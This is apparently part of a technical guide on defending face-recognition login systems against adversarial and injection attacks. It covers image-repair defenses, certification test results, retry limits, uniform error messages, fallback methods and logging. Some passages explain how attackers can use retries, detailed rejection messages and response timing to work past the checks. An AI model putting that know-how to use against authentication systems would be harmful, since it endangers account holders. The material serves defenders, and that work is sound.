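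Adversarial training is the most direct defense against changes too small for a pixel check to detect, but only a partial one. Zhou, Liang and Chen observed in *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition* (2020) that it works well against the attacks used in training but leaves networks vulnerable to black-box attacks. Even the best robust classifiers in Tramèr's comparison failed on many photographs when only small changes were allowed, though face matchers may do better or worse.

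Adversarial training usually makes the matcher somewhat less accurate on unaltered images, and the operator needs access to the matcher's parameters to do it. The buyer of a closed product can only ask the vendor to do it, then test the result.

### Repairing an image instead of refusing it

Some defenses try to remove the perturbation and pass the cleaned image to the matcher. Zhou, Liang and Chen designed one for faces, called A-VAE. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and draws a new image from it. The code has some randomness, so one input can produce many slightly different faces. A-VAE works as follows:

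1. It shrinks the image to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. The encoder generates 1,000 random codes that fit the small image.
3. The decoder draws a face of 128 by 128 pixels from each code.
4. The software compares these faces with the original input, pixel by pixel, and gives the closest one to the matcher.

Shrinking the image removes much of the perturbation. An autoencoder normally learns to reproduce its input exactly, so it would also learn to copy perturbations. Zhou and colleagues instead trained theirs against a second network that learned to distinguish the autoencoder's faces from real ones, using 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people.

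In tests on 6,000 pairs of LFW photographs, A-VAE reportedly defended better than earlier methods against FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. These results deserve some caution because PixelDefend's cleaning also looked strong until attackers approximated its gradient, and the same approach might work against A-VAE. The tests also used a loose false match rate of 1%.

A-VAE repairs every image, including genuine ones that need no repair. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, a paper later retitled *One Stone, Two Birds*, repaired only the images that a detector had flagged. Their detector is a batch test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They adjusted its kernel on attacked examples to maximize

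MMD² / σ

where σ measures how much MMD² varies by chance. They then trained a denoiser, a network that removes perturbations. During training, they added random noise to attacked images with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The denoiser learned to produce images that had a small MMD from genuine ones and that the classifier labeled correctly.

A batch that passes the test goes straight to the classifier, and a flagged batch goes through the denoiser first, so the genuine images in a mixed batch aren't discarded. Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier defenses on both unaltered and attacked images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even against attackers who knew the defense. They did not test face verification, and a login service can't wait for a batch to fill up.

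They also offer a theoretical reason why batch tests resist informed attackers:

error on attacked images ≤ error on genuine images + d

Here *d* is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of images. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of genuine images and *d* is 0.06, it can be wrong on at most 8% of attacked ones. An attacker who makes *d* small to evade the detector must therefore succeed less often.

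The bound is much less useful for ordinary login traffic. If 100 of a million logins are attacks, the traffic as a whole differs from genuine traffic by at most *d* = 0.0002. The bound allows up to 200 additional errors per million logins, so all 100 attacks could succeed.

More basically, repairing an image at login can turn a correct rejection into an acceptance. If an attacker injects a stolen recording or a generated face of the enrolled person, the repair may remove the unusual pixel statistics and leave a face that matches. If the attacker instead perturbs a photograph of their own face, a perfect repair restores that face and the matcher rejects it, which is no better than rejecting the image without repair. Repair is better suited to searching for people who try to dodge recognition, because there the system needs to recover the original identity.

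### How products are tested

Laboratories test presentation attack detection against ISO/IEC 30107-3 and injection attack detection against a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, whose current Swedish edition is SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). The specification doesn't cover presentation attack tests or evaluations of cryptographic hardware, so a pass doesn't show that a camera's signatures are secure. An international standard for injection tests should follow in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

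Regulators increasingly expect these tests, as NIST's injection attack requirements in SP 800-63-4 show. Singal (2026) reported in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that companies issuing legally recognized electronic signatures and certificates in the European Union need tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and matcher performance by the end of 2026.

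DHS added deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents to its own trials in September 2026, according to Kimery (2026) in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. Singal (2026) reported in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that the second round will use harder data and that DHS plans to publish vendors' names with their results in the third. Naming vendors will help buyers, because the RIVR liveness results identified products only by codes and left vendors to decide whether to reveal which results were theirs.

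Private laboratories have reported many perfect scores. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced on October 5 that its WebCapture software had passed an independent test. In *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, Burt (2026) reports that the laboratory BixeLab ran the test and that the software blocked every injection attack. In *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia's local IAD provider*, Burt (2026) counts eight other providers that had passed independent injection tests by September.

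The number of attacks behind the phrase "every attack" varies widely between tests. BixeLab's *Letter of Confirmation* (2025) for FaceTec covers 48 injection attempts. Two later BixeLab tests used 600 each, one for Aware, which ID Tech Wire (2026) reported, and one that ADVANCE.AI describes in *The Next Frontier of Identity Fraud*. iBeta's *Idemia PAD Level 2 Passive Confirmation Letter* (2020) describes an earlier presentation attack test of Idemia's software, which used 750 attacks on one phone model.

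No attack succeeded in any of these four tests. The table gives the highest true success rates consistent with this result at 95% confidence, assuming independent attempts divided equally among the kinds of attack.

| Test | Attacks | Kinds of attack | Highest likely success rate overall | Highest likely rate for one kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, presentation, 2020 | 750 | 5 | 0.4% | 2% |
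| FaceTec, injection, 2025 | 48 | 4 | 6% | 22% |
| Aware, injection, 2026 | 600 | 10 | 0.5% | 5% |
| ADVANCE.AI, injection | 600 | 10 | 0.5% | 5% |

Even these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the FaceTec test, which used selfies, passport-style photographs, morphs and deepfake videos. None was a computed perturbation, so the test did not measure how the product handles adversarial examples. BixeLab also restricts its findings to the stated software versions and conditions, and notes that the US laboratory accreditation program did not yet cover injection tests.

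Test levels can also be confusing. In a Level 1 presentation attack test, the laboratory uses only simple, readily available methods and spends at most eight hours on each kind of attack, according to iBeta's *Identy Fingerprint PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026). Level 2 in Ingenium's separate scheme for injection attacks is much more demanding, with at least three injection methods, 15 kinds of prepared image or video, and 30 days of work.

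A higher level doesn't necessarily mean more attempts either. BixeLab's Level 3 presentation attack test of the product TrueID used 100 attacks and 40 genuine presentations, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*. BixeLab warns that people often quote Level 3 results outside the conditions of the test, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking*.

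A buyer should ask for the full test report and check the number of attempts of each kind, the software version, and the share of genuine users refused. For example, the face verification company iProov (2026) reports that Ingenium found no successful injection method in 40 days, and that the product refused 1.3% of genuine presentations.

### A fresh capture and a limit on attempts

After a rejection, the system should ask for a new picture. Suppose a check rejects 10,000 genuine logins a day, 8,000 because of temporary problems such as glare or movement and 2,000 because of the user's phone or skin tone. A new picture will help most users in the first group but few in the second, who need another way to log in.

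Retries also help attackers. If the check catches 90% of an attacker's images, and each new image has an independent chance of passing, the attacker has a 41% chance of getting past it within five attempts and an 88% chance within 20. In BixeLab's test of FaceTec, the product responded to injection attempts with "Retry Required" or an equivalent rejection. A laboratory can count that as a success, but a service using the product still has to limit retries.

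The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) have included a rate limit since a 2017 draft. How a service counts attempts matters as much as how many it allows. A limit of five attempts a day allows 150 in a month, so the count should reset only after a successful login. The service should count attempts by device and network address as well as by account, since an attacker may try one image on many accounts.

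A strict limit also lets a stranger lock someone out by failing on purpose. To avoid this, the service can disable face login on that account and leave the other methods available.

### What to tell the user

An attacker can use a detailed error message to correct a rejected image. If the screen shows that the image's noise is 3.10 and the limit is 2.93, the attacker knows which statistic to change and by how much.

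Rejection messages can help an attacker even if they contain no numbers. Suppose an attacker can adjust one property of an image that affects only the pixel check and another that affects only the matcher. Each has 20 possible settings, of which one works. If the system shows "unusual image" and "face not recognized" as separate messages, the attacker can find the two settings one after the other, in at most 20 + 20 = 40 attempts. If it shows the same message for both, the search could take 20 × 20 = 400 attempts. Using the same message and allowing only a few attempts makes the search impractical on a single account.

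Response times can also reveal whether the pixel check or the matcher rejected an image. If the pixel check rejects an image in 20 milliseconds and the matcher takes 300, the attacker can tell them apart. The system can avoid this by sending every answer the same total time after the request.

Genuine users who are refused still need advice, so the system can show everyone the same suggestions after any refusal, such as cleaning the lens, facing a light and holding the phone still. Staff who help refused users may need to see the reason for the refusal, but they should confirm the caller's identity before discussing it.

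### Another way to log in

An attacker can choose the weakest way into an account. Suppose an attack on the face login succeeds 0.1% of the time and an attack on the fallback, a code sent by text message, succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who tries both gets in about 5.1% of the time. Reducing the success rate against the face login to 0.01% lowers this only to about 5.0%.

The fallback should therefore be at least as hard to attack as the face login. A passkey on a previously registered device is a good choice for an online account, and a badge with a PIN may be enough for an office door. The system also has to limit PIN guesses. Five guesses at a random four-digit PIN succeed only 0.05% of the time, but people often choose PINs that are easier to guess.

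Changing the enrolled face needs stronger proof than a single login. Otherwise, an attacker who gets through the fallback once can enroll their own face and use the account from then on.

### What to record

For each attempt, the service should record the pixel statistics, the p-value, the matcher's score, the result of each control, the device model and the software version. It should also record the account, network address and time, so that attempts can be grouped for a batch test. The service should investigate patterns such as 40 similar refusals from one device on 40 accounts, because a single refusal is weak evidence of an attack.

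The log should also show whether the user later proved their identity another way. This helps the operator estimate the false alarm rate and find genuine images to add to the reference set.

These records include the matcher scores that some attacks need, so few people should have access to them. The pixel statistics are enough for most monitoring, and the service can delete the face images after a short period unless an investigator needs them.
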